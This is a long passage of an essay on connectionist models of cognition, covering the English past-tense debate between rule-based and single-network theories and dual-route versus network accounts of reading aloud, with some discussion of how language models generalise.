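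Backpropagation needs a target for every output, and critics objected that children rarely have a teacher who supplies one. Learning by prediction began as an answer to this objection. Rogers and McClelland write that the teacher "may be nothing more than the sequence of experiences". A learner who guesses what comes next finds out a moment later whether the guess was right. Elman trained small networks this way around 1990, and language models learn from text the same way.

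When a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, the error signal at each output unit is also target minus activation, as in the delta rule. The output units give the probability of each possible next fragment, and training raises the probability of the one that actually comes next. The target is 1 for that fragment and 0 for the others. Suppose that after "The dog" a model gives "barked" a probability of 0.6, "slept" 0.3 and "sang" 0.1, and the text continues with "slept". The error signals are −0.6 for "barked", 0.7 for "slept" and −0.1 for "sang".

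*The New Associationism* finds the same pattern beyond language, arguing that learning driven by evaluative feedback underlies systems as different as language models and game-playing programs. These systems differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the feedback. Text supplies it with almost no extra work, whereas a program learning chess or Go may have to play itself millions of times. The paper concludes that this vindicates a modest associationism, the old doctrine that one gradual learning process operates in every domain. Papert saw the same resemblance in 1988 but meant it as a criticism, describing connectionism as "behaviorism in computer's clothing".

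### The case for continuity

Rogers and McClelland claim more than common ancestry. They sympathetically report the idea that neural networks needed to approach the scale of natural learning before their power became apparent. A young child sees millions of images and hears millions of words a year, with a brain of 10 to 100 billion neurons. On this view, the principles of the 1980s were sound, but small models could show only a little of what those principles would achieve with enough experience.

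McClelland still defends a version of this position. *The Emergent Mind* (2025), which he wrote with the psychologist Gaurav Suri, treats human and machine intelligence together. Suri and McClelland summarise it in *The Science of Emergence* by saying that the firing of one neuron is a fairly basic event, but that billions of neurons together produce the abilities of a mind. The PDP volumes opened with the same idea, describing intelligence as emerging from the interactions of many simple units.

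In *The Emergent Mind*, a Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute podcast episode named after the book, host Nicholas Weiler puts the point more strongly, describing today's language models as based on network architectures that researchers originally developed to study the brain. That is accurate for units, weights and distributed codes, but misleading for the transformer, which engineers designed for translating text. McClelland is more guarded in the same episode, saying that people learn "far more efficiently than our machines do" and that nobody yet knows how to build learning rules that would let a machine match them. This creates a difficulty for the argument from scale. Language models became fluent after reading vastly more words than any child hears, so their success leaves open whether the same principles would work with as little language as a child gets.

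Papert raised a different doubt, which applies to any argument from shared parts. Molecular biology explains how life started, but it does not explain why tigers have stripes. Similarly, two systems built from similar units may have little in common at the level psychologists study. Researchers have reason to look for similar processes in people and deep networks because the machinery is continuous, but they still have to find them.

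### Guest and Martin's two connectionisms

Guest and Martin accept the line of descent, writing that current AI owes much of its success to connectionism. They set aside networks that serve purely as engineering, such as those that unlock a phone by recognising a face, and examine networks as scientific instruments. Their method is what Guest calls a metatheoretical calculus, a term *What Makes a Good Theory* uses for any formal or semi-formal description of how scientists assess their theories.

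Guest and Martin call connectionism before about 2010 "classical" and connectionism after it "modern". This sense of "classical" is unrelated to Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical theory. The date marks when graphics processors made deep networks practical for many scientists. Guest and Martin distinguish the two periods by their goals, questions and mechanisms, and Guest (2026) repeats this division in *The metatheoretical calculus of connectionism*.

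In their account, classical connectionism aims to find out what a theory implies. They take this from McClelland's *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science* (2009), which holds that models explore ideas about mental processes and are not meant to capture those processes fully. Simplification is a virtue because it makes the consequences of the central ideas easier to see. A good fit to the data never shows that a model is the true explanation. The research question that follows from this goal is whether connectionist principles *can* produce human-like abilities and behaviour.

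To describe the modern goal, they quote the neuroscientist Josh McDermott, who said in 2021 that the goal of science is "to be able to predict what systems are going to do", and that neural networks bring neuroscience closer to this. They also quote Jonas Kubilius, for whom understanding a phenomenon means, above all, predicting all the variation in the data that is not noise, for any input the model is supposed to cover. By that standard, a simplification that lowers accuracy only makes the model worse.

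The difference matters most for mechanism. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a mechanistic explanation as one that shows how a system's properties arise from the causal interactions of its parts. Very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, so a network whose activity correlates with a brain's may work quite differently. Guest and Martin accuse researchers of inferring too quickly from such correlations that a network does what people do. A later section discusses when, if ever, that inference is justified.

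Guest and Martin hope that clearer reasoning will prevent another cycle of enthusiasm and collapse. They quote a researcher who remarked on the "explosive infatuation" with networks in 1989 and observe that the words would fit today.

### Testing the division

Some work fits the division very well. The letter-perception model of 1981 is classical in every respect. McClelland and Rumelhart built it to explore an idea about reading, and the SPCT prediction was a test of that idea, not the purpose of the model. A 2014 study by Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte is at the other extreme. They compared networks with activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and reported that one network-based representation "fully explains our IT data".

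The date is harder to defend. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's mathematical account of learning in stages dates from 2013, yet its goal was understanding. *An Introduction to Connectionist Theories of Semantic Cognition* still uses it to explain how children's knowledge develops. In *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines*, a talk he gave as a member of both Stanford and Google DeepMind, McClelland repeats the classical goal word for word, telling scientists that models are "tools for exploring the implications of ideas".

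Not everyone before 2010 was classical in this sense either. *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) distinguished two uses of networks. Some researchers used them as a kind of statistical tool, to implement theories they already had and analyse complex data. Others took from them general principles for developing new theories. This distinction does not quite match Guest and Martin's, but it shows that connectionists disagreed about the purpose of their models long before deep learning.

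Another awkward case comes from Guest and Martin's own earlier paper. They cite a 2004 article by Rogers and colleagues, which they assign to the classical approach, as an example of inferring a shared process from a good fit. Rogers and colleagues write that the match between model and patients suggests that the model's representations "may provide a good analog" to those in people. This inference has the same form as the one from 2014, though "may provide" is a much weaker claim than "fully explains".

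Researchers in both periods have also tended to repair a model that fails. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a deep network label a panda as a gibbon. Guest and Martin point out that researchers usually respond by adjusting the network or its training, and seldom conclude that it is unlike a human. Connectionists answered Massaro similarly, by adding random variation to their models and keeping the feedback. But McClelland could identify which assumption had caused the error, which is much harder to do with a deep network of many millions of weights.

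The sharpest contrast is therefore in when researchers turn to the mechanism. Classical modellers usually proposed a mechanism and built a network to see what followed from it. Researchers who use a deep network as a model often take one that somebody else trained to perform well, then look for its mechanism. The experiment that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer shows that they can find one. Some neuroscientists also use deep networks to ask a classical question, building sets of networks that differ in one biological detail to learn what that detail contributes. Goal, question and mechanism are thus separate criteria, and a project may be classical by one and modern by another. Guest and Martin allow for some of this overlap by calling the classical and modern approaches "tendencies". Their distinction describes ways of using a network better than it describes periods or types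 of network.

Guest and Martin note that private industry now puts money into the science, and that the code and training data of many models are proprietary. This change since 2010 has no real precedent in the PDP years. Rumelhart and McClelland could retrain a network with one element changed whenever a critic objected, but a psychologist who studies a commercial language model often cannot find out what it was trained on, let alone retrain it without the disputed data.

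## Do rules need their own mechanism? The English past tense

The connectionist model that critics have examined most closely turns English verbs into their past tenses. The task is small, but the classical and connectionist theories explain it in conflicting ways. The classical theory uses a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for the past tenses of about 180 irregular ones, such as "went", "sang" and "kept". The connectionist model produces both regular and irregular past tenses with the same weights.

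### "Went", "goed" and "went" again

Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) describes three stages in children's speech. At first a child uses only a few past tenses, mostly of very common verbs, and tends to get them right. A typical list is "came", "got", "gave", "looked", "needed", "took" and "went", of which only "looked" and "needed" are regular. Later the child knows many more verbs, most of them regular, and starts to say "goed" and "comed". Finally the correct irregular forms return, so accuracy on irregular verbs follows a U-shaped curve with age.

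In the middle stage, children can also inflect verbs they have never heard. The psychologist Jean Berko showed this in 1958 with the wug test, named after one of its invented words. A child who hears that a man is "ricking" will often say that yesterday he "ricked". Since children do not hear "ricked" or "goed" from adults, many researchers concluded that the children had discovered a rule.

The stages overlap a good deal. Children take several years to stop making these errors, and one child may say "went", "goed" and "wented" in the same conversation. Errors like "goed" are more common early, and errors like "wented" become more frequent later.

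### The 1986 model

Rumelhart and McClelland's network has 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. It has no hidden units. Every input unit connects directly to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights, all starting at zero.

Words vary in length, but the number of units is fixed. The network therefore represents each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds, an idea from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. "Came" becomes start–k–ay, k–ay–m and ay–m–end. With 35 speech sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, and a network with a unit for each would need almost two billion weights. Rumelhart and McClelland used coarser units, called Wickelfeatures, that detect triples of phonetic features. One responds to any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, so both "came" and "bid" turn it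 on. Each triple of sounds turns on 16 Wickelfeatures, along with about 90% of the most similar ones, which helps the network generalise.

Each output unit comes on with a probability equal to the logistic function of (net − θ)/T, where net is the unit's net input, θ is its threshold and T is a constant, set to 200, that controls how random the response is. A unit whose net input exceeds its threshold by 600 comes on about 95% of the time. The model learns by an all-or-nothing form of the delta rule, in which each error changes the weights from all active input units by 1 and moves the threshold by 1 in the opposite direction.

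Training followed a schedule meant to resemble a child's experience, in which a few common verbs come first and the vocabulary then grows quickly:

| Phase | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs | Passes through the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 very common verbs | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| The same 10 plus 410 less common verbs | 336 | 84 | 190 |
| Test on 86 new, rarer verbs | 72 | 14 | None |

During the first ten passes, the network learned regular and irregular verbs equally well. When the other 410 verbs were added, its performance on the common irregular verbs fell, and for about twenty passes forms such as "gived" were stronger than "gave". The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network produced nearly all the features of all 420 verbs correctly.

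Rumelhart and McClelland explain U-shaped learning with a network of only eight input and eight output units. Every input turns on one unit from 1–3, one from 4–6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so (2, 5, 8) becomes (2, 5, 7). Of the 18 possible inputs, only (1, 4, 7) is an exception, and it stays unchanged. The network is first trained on just these two examples, 20 times each, and gets each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. Then it is trained on all 18. After ten passes it wrongly applies the swap to the exception too, because the other 17 examples all change the weights in favour of swapping. But the weights change only after errors. Once the regular examples produce few errors, they rarely change the weights, and errors on the exception can gradually adjust them. After 500 passes the network gets all 18 right nearly every time.

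The verb model also reproduced finer details of children's speech. Preschoolers often leave a verb unchanged if it already ends in "t" or "d", and the network came to do the same. Both regularised verbs like "blow" more often than verbs like "feel", whose past tense ends in "t". Errors like "wented" became more common relative to errors like "goed" as training went on.

On the 86 new verbs, the network produced over 90% of the features correctly, and almost 85% for the irregular ones. A stricter test let it build any string of sounds. This took so much computing (28 hours for the 86 verbs) that Rumelhart and McClelland used it only here. In the rest of the study they scored the features directly or compared the output with a short list of likely answers, which could not reveal a strange answer that was missing from the list. For the 72 new regular verbs, the strict test gave these results:

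| Forms that reached the threshold for a response | Number of verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one other | 12 |
| Only incorrect forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

The network regularised most of the new irregular verbs, giving "catched" and "digged", but it also produced "wept" and "clung", which were not in its training data. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out what the rules are, or even that there are any.

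### Pinker and Prince's objections

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Steven Pinker and Alan Prince called the model a "tour de force" but argued that it was wrong about nearly everything it set out to explain. In a later reply to questions about the paper, they pointed out that their concern was how people actually learn the past tense, and that they had never claimed such a network could never learn it.

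They first objected to the coding. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight). Both break into the same set of triples, so the network represents them identically. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they sound alike and languages often change one such sequence into the other, as when English "brid" became "bird". With this coding, the network can learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it can learn to copy it, yet no language forms words by reversal. And because the input consists only of sounds, the network must give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although the correct forms are "rang" and "wrung".

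Another objection was that the model sometimes failed to generalise. For six ordinary verbs, including "jump", "soak" and "glare", it produced no response above the threshold. Pinker and Prince attributed this to the network having nothing that stands for "any verb stem". It learns responses to particular sounds, so it may give no clear answer for a verb with an unfamiliar combination of sounds, whereas a rule would still apply.

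Some answers were also bizarre. The network gave "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", and it marked some verbs twice, as in "typeded". Pinker and Prince counted 14 verbs with answers that people would be unlikely to give. Together with the six that had no answer, they made up 20 failures out of 72, or 28%. Rumelhart and McClelland counted 60 of the 72 as verbs whose correct form had reached the threshold. The counts differ mainly because of verbs like "drip", for which both "dripped" and "drippeded" reached the threshold. Rumelhart and McClelland treated this as a success, and Pinker and Prince treated it as a failure. Rumelhart and McClelland also pointed out that the children in Berko's study gave regular past tenses for invented verbs only 51% of the time. But the network had finished its training, so it is better compared with an adult than with a young child.

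The most damaging objection was to the U-shaped curve. The model's performance dropped exactly when its training list changed from 20% regular verbs to 80%. Pinker and Prince looked for a similar change in speech records from three children known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. About half of the verbs each child used were regular, and the proportion hardly changed before or during the period of errors. Children also make the same kind of error with plural nouns, even though nearly all English plurals are regular from the start, so the proportion of regular nouns doesn't jump. Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before first saying "foots" at three years and nine months.

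Pinker and Prince also showed that graded learning is not unique to networks by sketching a simple program that learns rules from examples. From "tip" and "tipped" it forms the rule "add t after p", and from "walk" and "walked" the rule "add t after k". It then merges these into one rule that covers similar consonants and has a strength of 2. Each further example adds 1 to that strength. To choose a past tense, the program multiplies each rule's strength by how well the rule fits the verb. For example, the rule behind "spoke" scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, while the regular rule scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Once the regular rule reaches a strength of 4, it scores 0.8 and the program produces "speaked". Pinker and Prince did not offer this as a serious theory of how children learn, but it shows that such errors are not evidence for networks in particular.

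In a letter the same year, Prince and Pinker (1988) gave a version of the implementation dilemma. They argued that pattern associators like this one make interesting predictions but explain only some of the facts, whereas more powerful networks can do anything and so explain nothing until someone specifies the rules they implement.

### What later networks put right

Some of these faults were specific to one design. In 1991, Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach replaced the triples with a template that gave each sound its own slot, and they added hidden units trained by backpropagation. In the new coding, "slit" and "silt" had sounds in common, and "albal" differed from "albalbal". This removed the worst problems with the coding, though the designers still had to supply the template.

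Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman addressed the training schedule. They trained networks with hidden units on artificial verbs whose past tenses added an ending, changed a vowel, stayed the same or were unrelated to the stem. They also varied the number of verbs of each type and how often each occurred. The networks' performance on individual verbs got worse and then recovered at different times, even when the list of verbs stayed the same throughout training. Marchman had found a similar pattern in children, whose errors come and go verb by verb rather than affecting all irregular verbs at once. This answers the charge that connectionists can produce U-shaped learning only by suddenly changing the training list, but Pinker and Prince's criticism of the 1986 schedule still stands.

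A network that receives only the sounds of words cannot distinguish homophones such as "ring" and "wring", however well it codes them, so it also needs some information about which word is meant. In 1999 Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg built a model that included meaning, which became important in the argument over brain damage.

### Words and rules against a single mechanism

Pinker's alternative, the words-and-rules theory, adopts part of the connectionist account. A speaker first searches memory for an irregular form, such as "went", and if there is none, a rule adds "-ed". Memory works by association, much like a network, which explains why people sometimes offer "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling". The rule is symbolic and applies to any verb stem, whatever its sound, meaning or frequency.

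Pinker and Michael Ullman debated this theory with McClelland and Patterson in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002). McClelland and Patterson argued that a separate rule system should appear suddenly in children, apply equally to all verbs, and be vulnerable to damage on its own. If a single network produces the past tense, the ability should instead develop gradually, vary across verbs, and have no separate rule component to damage.

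Pinker's side had cited a child named Adam as evidence that children acquire a rule suddenly. His use of the regular ending rose from 0 to 100% in the three months around his first error like "goed". James Hoeffner noted that one could equally well say it rose from 24% to 44% over six months. The 100% figure came from eight observations. Across all three children, the change took about a year.

Pinker and Sandeep Prasada tested invented verbs and found that people accept a regular ending on odd-sounding ones such as "ploamph" as readily as on ordinary-sounding ones such as "plip", once the oddness of the stem itself is taken into account. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes then used only natural-sounding invented verbs and found that people gave higher ratings to regular past tenses when a verb sounded like a group of real verbs that are reliably regular. For example, English has more than 300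 verbs ending in a voiceless fricative, such as "rush" and "laugh", and all of them are regular. This result counts against one uniform rule, but not against rules altogether, since Albright and Hayes explained it with a model that contains many rules of varying reliability.

Meaning also affects how people form the past tense. Michael Ramscar asked people for the past tense of the made-up verb "frink". They usually said "frank" when the context suggested something like drinking, but more of them said "frinked" when it suggested something like blinking. Under the words-and-rules theory, meaning might help someone remember an irregular form, but it should not affect the rule.

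German plurals seemed to offer the clearest case for a rule. Only a few German nouns form their plural with "-s", yet speakers add it to names and foreign words, as if it were the default when memory fails. A network that follows the majority should not behave this way. But Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa found that speakers did not use "-s" consistently in the cases that supposedly required it. The ending was nearly universal only for surnames. Two members of the Mann family are "Manns", but two girls called Ulrike can be "Ulriken".

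McClelland and Patterson also argued that irregular verbs are less irregular than they seem. "Kept" changes the vowel of "keep" but ends in a "t" sound, as the regular "keeped" would. Of 181 irregular verbs, 59% have past tenses ending in "d" or "t", and all but four share something with the regular pattern. English past tenses are therefore a quasi-regular domain, like English spelling. In a single network, "kept" can use many of the same weights as "stepped", plus others that change the vowel. In the words-and-rules theory, memory stores "kept" whole, so its final "t" is unrelated to the rule.

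### Evidence from brain damage

If the brain has a separate rule system, an injury might destroy it and leave irregular verbs intact. Ullman and colleagues described a patient with damage to the front of the left hemisphere who correctly formed the past tense of 69% of irregular verbs, but only 20% of regular verbs and 5% of invented ones.

McClelland and Patterson suspected a difficulty with pronunciation. The regular past tenses in that test ended in two consonants on average, and the irregular ones in 1.2. With Helen Bird and other colleagues, they found ten patients who did better on irregular verbs, then tested them again with regular and irregular past tenses matched for the complexity of their sounds:

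| Task | Unmatched verbs: irregular, regular | Matched verbs: irregular, regular |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the past tense | 37%, 20% | 26%, 29% |
| Repeating a word | 68%, 47% | 65%, 64% |
| Reading a word aloud | 44%, 24% | 41%, 27% |

After matching, the advantage for irregular verbs disappeared in two of the three tasks. A patient can repeat "stepped" without applying any rule, so the gap in the repetition task before matching suggests that the patients had trouble saying the words. The advantage in reading remained. McClelland and Patterson attributed it to past tenses such as "ground" and "rose", which are also names of concrete things and so easier to read. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it to account for a result that did not fit their account.

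Other patients have more trouble with irregular verbs, particularly if they have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings. Joanisse and Seidenberg's network explains this without a separate memory for irregular forms. Sound alone usually favours the regular ending, and the network relies partly on a verb's meaning to produce an irregular form instead. Damage to the units for meaning therefore harms irregular verbs most.

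An inherited disorder had also seemed to support a separate rule system. Early tests on the KE family suggested that a single gene defect particularly affected regular endings. When Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues tested the family with a longer, better-controlled list of verbs, the affected members had as much difficulty with irregular verbs as with regular ones. They also had many other problems with both language and nonlinguistic tasks.

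These findings remove the best evidence for a rule system that can fail on its own. Such a system may still exist, since ten patients are a small sample and a future patient might show the pattern even with matched words. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had "won", but thought the model's central ideas had spread through much of the study of language.

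### The reruns of 2018 to 2020

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the problem with an encoder–decoder, a design from machine translation. One recurrent network reads the stem and another produces the past tense, each working one sound at a time. The second network uses attention to refer back to the stem. The design needs no Wickelfeatures or template, can handle words of any length, and learns its own representation of each sound.

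The network learned both regular and irregular verbs almost perfectly, and Kirov and Cotterell concluded that most of the 1988 criticisms no longer applied. They deliberately set aside whether the network used rules, and they could not tell whether it had developed one pathway or two. Its success therefore does not decide between the theories, but it does show that a network can master the past tense without a built-in rule.

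Kirov and Cotterell also reported that their network handled invented verbs much as people do. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, tested this claim by training the same design 20 times from different random starting weights. All 20 networks learned the real verbs well, but their agreement with people on Albright and Hayes's invented verbs varied widely, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. The results Kirov and Cotterell reported in 2018 were near the top of these ranges.

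Part of this spread could come from the measure. The networks often gave more than 98% of the probability to one answer, so tiny differences among the remaining probabilities could change the rankings. Corkery and colleagues also checked whether each network's five most likely answers included the past tenses that Albright and Hayes had considered plausible, and the results again varied. The networks usually agreed on the best past tense but rarely on the second best.

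People differ too, so Corkery and colleagues then treated 50 networks as 50 participants and combined their answers. Like people, the networks used irregular forms more often for invented verbs that resembled many real irregular ones. But the combined answers matched people's choices for individual verbs less well than Albright and Hayes's older rule-based model did. The 1986 network had failed on some real verbs it had not seen. The newer networks gave sensible answers but not in the same proportions as people, so their weakness was harder to notice.

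Kate McCurdy and colleagues extended the comparison to German plurals in 2020. The German speakers in their study varied considerably in how they pluralised invented nouns, and they used two of the endings more often with unusual-sounding nouns. Encoder–decoder networks learned to extend the most frequent type of plural, but they reproduced neither the speakers' variety nor their greater use of those two endings with unusual-sounding nouns. This partly supports the old objection that networks apply the most common pattern, whereas people have a sense of which endings suit unfamiliar words.

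### Do language models use rules or analogies?

The past tenses of common verbs appear many times in a language model's training data, so invented words are a better test of how the model generalises. Researchers usually ask whether it applies a rule or copies the pattern of similar words it has seen. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the language model GPT-J with one rule-based model and one analogical model on turning invented adjectives into nouns, as in "available" to "availability" or "selfish" to "selfishness". Analogy played a larger part in GPT-J's choices than researchers had generally assumed. However, this task involves making new words rather than inflecting existing ones, and it is less regular than the past tense, so it gives analogy more room.

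Connectionists reject the claim that a network without explicit rules must work by analogy. McClelland and Patterson argue that how rule-like a network's behaviour is depends on how regular its training material is. They point to the English ending "-ing", which has no exceptions. A network trained on such a pattern can behave almost as if it followed a rule that applies to every verb.

More recent tests have covered other languages. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) asked language models and native speakers for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages (Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish). The models' accuracy followed the size of the language community more closely than the complexity of the grammar, presumably because larger communities produce more text to learn from. However, the test cannot show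 whether the models used rules or analogies. Each invented noun was a real noun with a different first consonant, so a model could get the plural right by copying how the real noun forms its plural.

A harder problem comes from Spanish, where the verb "poner" (to put) has the stem "pong-" in "pongo" and "ponga" but "pon-" in "pones". *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained transformers to produce one form of a verb from two others, such as "pongas" from "pongo" and "ponga", and compared them with 107 Spanish speakers who had done the same task with 15 invented verbs. The transformers learned the pattern in real verbs, but none of them extended it to the invented ones as people did. The gap that Corkery and colleagues found was still there with a newer design and another language.

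These studies infer the mechanism from the answers. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) instead examines a language model's internal representations to study the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word. The information needed for the choice lies along a single direction in the space of patterns that the model uses to represent word fragments. The model may not use this information, so the study describes a wug test with invented fragments that differ only along that direction. If the choice of article changes with that difference, the model is using the sound feature rather than recalling which article went with a familiar word.

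### What would settle the dispute

Matching people's answers more closely will not by itself settle whether rules need their own mechanism. McClelland and Patterson concede that a rule-based model could behave exactly like a network if its rules had graded strengths, grew stronger with experience, and depended on sound, meaning and individual words. The two sides would then be back to their older disagreement about whether the rules summarise what the network does or the network implements the rules.

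Experimenters can still test the stronger claim that regular verbs have their own mechanism. "Stepped" and "slept" make a useful pair because they end in the same sounds, but only "stepped" should need the rule. The decisive evidence would come from patients who can repeat and understand both words, yet consistently fail to produce "stepped" from "step" while still producing "slept" from "sleep". If several patients showed this pattern across many matched pairs, a single mechanism would be hard to defend. If damage that impaired "stepped" also regularly impaired the ending of "slept" but spared verbs like "sang", which add no ending, that would cast serious doubt on a separate rule.

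Researchers can run the same experiment with far more control on a language model. They can look for the internal components that add "-ed" to invented verbs, switch them off, and check whether the model still produces "slept". The result would show whether a network that learned from examples had developed a separate rule, but not whether people have one.

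## Reading aloud and its disorders: one route or two

Psychologists have asked the same question about reading aloud, and they have far more data on it than on the past tense. Reading is also a good test of how people come to follow rules. Rogers and McClelland point out that evolution cannot have prepared people for alphabetic writing, so readers must have learned whatever rule-like knowledge they have of it.

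MINT follows the usual correspondences between English letters and sounds. PINT is an exception, because its vowel is the one in "pine". RINT is not a word, but skilled readers can pronounce it at once, usually to rhyme with MINT. Readers could pronounce MINT and RINT by applying the usual correspondences, and MINT and PINT by remembering individual words, so it seems natural to suppose that they do both.

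But English spelling is quasi-regular, and its words do not divide neatly into regular words and exceptions. Only one letter of PINT is irregular, so a separate store for exceptions would also have to hold the ordinary sounds of P, N and T. Regular words also differ in how many similarly spelled words are pronounced like them. Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996), in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, call these words "friends" and similarly spelled words that are pronounced differently "enemies". MINT has friends such as LINT, TINT and PRINT, and a single enemy, PINT. GOWN has friends such as DOWN and TOWN, but also enemies such as GROWN and SHOWN. People tend to read a word more slowly if it has many common enemies and few common friends.

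### Rules plus a store of words

The dual-route theory, whose best-known advocate is the psychologist Max Coltheart, holds that readers have two separate procedures. One applies rules that turn letters and groups of letters into sounds. It works for MINT and RINT but makes PINT rhyme with them. The other looks up whole words in memory, which works for MINT and PINT but not for RINT, which isn't a word. The two procedures produce different pronunciations of PINT, and resolving the conflict takes time. Many versions of the theory add a path from spelling through meaning to sound, but usually treat it as too slow to affect skilled reading.

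The main evidence comes from people whose reading changed after brain damage. Those with surface dyslexia read regular and invented words well but give exception words a regular pronunciation, such as "sue" for SEW. Those with phonological dyslexia read real words, including exceptions, much better than invented ones. Psychologists call this pair of opposite impairments a double dissociation. The dual-route theory explains it simply, attributing surface dyslexia to damage to the word store and phonological dyslexia to damage to the rules.

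### One network for every word

Seidenberg and McClelland (1989), in *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, challenged this theory with a network that contained neither rules nor a list of words. It had 400 units for spelling, 200 hidden units and 460 units for sound. The sound units were the Wickelfeatures of the past-tense model, and the spelling units responded to triples of letters. Seidenberg and McClelland trained the network by backpropagation on 2,897 one-syllable words, presenting common words more often than rare ones.

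After 250 sweeps through the list, the network got all but 77 words right (97.3%). Fourteen of its errors were regularisations, such as SPOOK pronounced to rhyme with BOOK. Similar words could also help the network. The experimenters had accidentally entered wrong pronunciations for a few words, and the network pronounced five of these correctly anyway. They had taught it JAYS with a final "s" sound, for example, but it used the "z" sound of DAYS.

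The network's fit to reading times was more important for the theory. In an earlier experiment by Seidenberg, students took these average times, in milliseconds, to start reading a word aloud:

| | Regular word | Exception word | Cost of irregularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 540 | 541 | 1 |
| Rare | 556 | 583 | 27 |

Irregularity slowed the students only on rare words. The network computed every pronunciation in a single pass, so it had no reading times. Seidenberg and McClelland used the error in its output instead, assuming that people can turn a clearer pattern into speech more quickly. The error showed the same interaction between frequency and regularity. Across 14 comparisons from eight experiments, the extra error for irregular words in the network had a correlation of 0.915 with the extra time people took to read them.

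The sigmoid activation function helps explain the interaction. Suppose frequency contributes 1 to the net input of a correct sound unit for a rare word and 3 for a common one, and regularity adds another 1. Regularity then raises the unit's activation from 0.73 to 0.88 for the rare word, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 for the common word, because the curve is already close to its ceiling. The dual-route theory can also explain the interaction, since the store may supply a common word before the rules have time to interfere. A second route is therefore unnecessary to explain this effect on reading times, though readers may still have one.

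### Invented words and the coding of spelling

In 1990 Derek Besner and colleagues tested the network on two lists of invented words. It pronounced 59% of one list and 51% of the other correctly, whereas skilled readers managed 94% and 89%. The scoring was somewhat stricter for the network, but Plaut and colleagues accept that its performance was inadequate even so. The failure was serious because the dual-route theory holds that no single system can read both exceptions and invented words, and therefore predicts that a network that has learned the exceptions will do badly on invented words.

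Seidenberg and McClelland blamed the network's small vocabulary, about a tenth of a skilled reader's, and the way it coded words. Coltheart and colleagues replied in 1993 that a program designed to learn rules did much better with the same vocabulary. Plaut and colleagues answered that the program's designers had given it considerable knowledge of how letters can correspond to sounds.

They then concentrated on the coding. LOG, GLAD and SPLIT all contain an L with the same sound, but they have no triple of letters in common. The 1989 network therefore had to learn about the L separately in each word, and what it learned might not help with an invented word. The new network had separate groups of units for the consonants before the vowel, the vowel, and the consonants after it, so all three words turned on the same L unit. The coding rarely needed to record the order of sounds within a group,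 because English usually allows only one. If a word starts with the sounds "s", "t" and "r", for example, they must come in that order. An extra unit for "ps" distinguished the ending of LAPSE from that of CLASP.

With 105 spelling units, 100 hidden units and 61 sound units, the network learned to read every word in a training list of 2,998. (For a spelling with two pronunciations, such as LEAD, it gave one of them.) It also read invented words about as well as people did:

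| Invented words | Regular answers from people | Regular answers from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Resembling only regular words, such as HEAN | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Resembling exceptions, such as HEAF | 78.3% | 72.1% |
| Besner's list, which includes odd spellings | 88.6% | 85.0% |

Most of the "wrong" answers in the second row were reasonable. By rule, GROOK should rhyme with SPOOK, but the network made it rhyme with TOOK, as 11 of the 12 OOK words in its training list do. People often gave answers of this kind too. But the network did have some real gaps. For example, it could not pronounce the second J in JINJE because no word in its training list had a J after the vowel.

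The result countered the claim that one system could not do both jobs, although the designers had helped by supplying a code suited to English syllables. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a beginning reader would have to learn the spelling part of such a code. John Bullinaria built networks without such elaborate coding, and the best of them learned the 1989 word list perfectly and read over 95% of a standard set of invented words correctly. Plaut and colleagues note, however, that word frequency had only a very weak effect on these networks.

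The hidden units in the 1996 network tended to contribute to reading both exceptions and invented words, rather than splitting into one group for exceptions and another for everything else, as a defender of two routes could suspect. Plaut and colleagues tested this by removing the units one at a time and recording which words the network then read less well. In a divided network, the units that mattered for many exceptions should have mattered for few invented words, but the correlation was positive (0.25). Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg had already concluded in *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords* (1995) that a single system can learn to read both.

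Another version of the network had feedback connections and took time to settle on an answer, so its settling times could directly model people's reading times. The settling times showed the same interaction between frequency and regularity. The network did not turn the invented word MAVE into a familiar neighbour such as GAVE, as a network that settles might, because it had learned opening consonants, vowels and final consonants as largely independent parts that it could recombine. In exception words, the consonants still worked this way, but the vowel depended on the whole spelling.

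### What damaging a network can show

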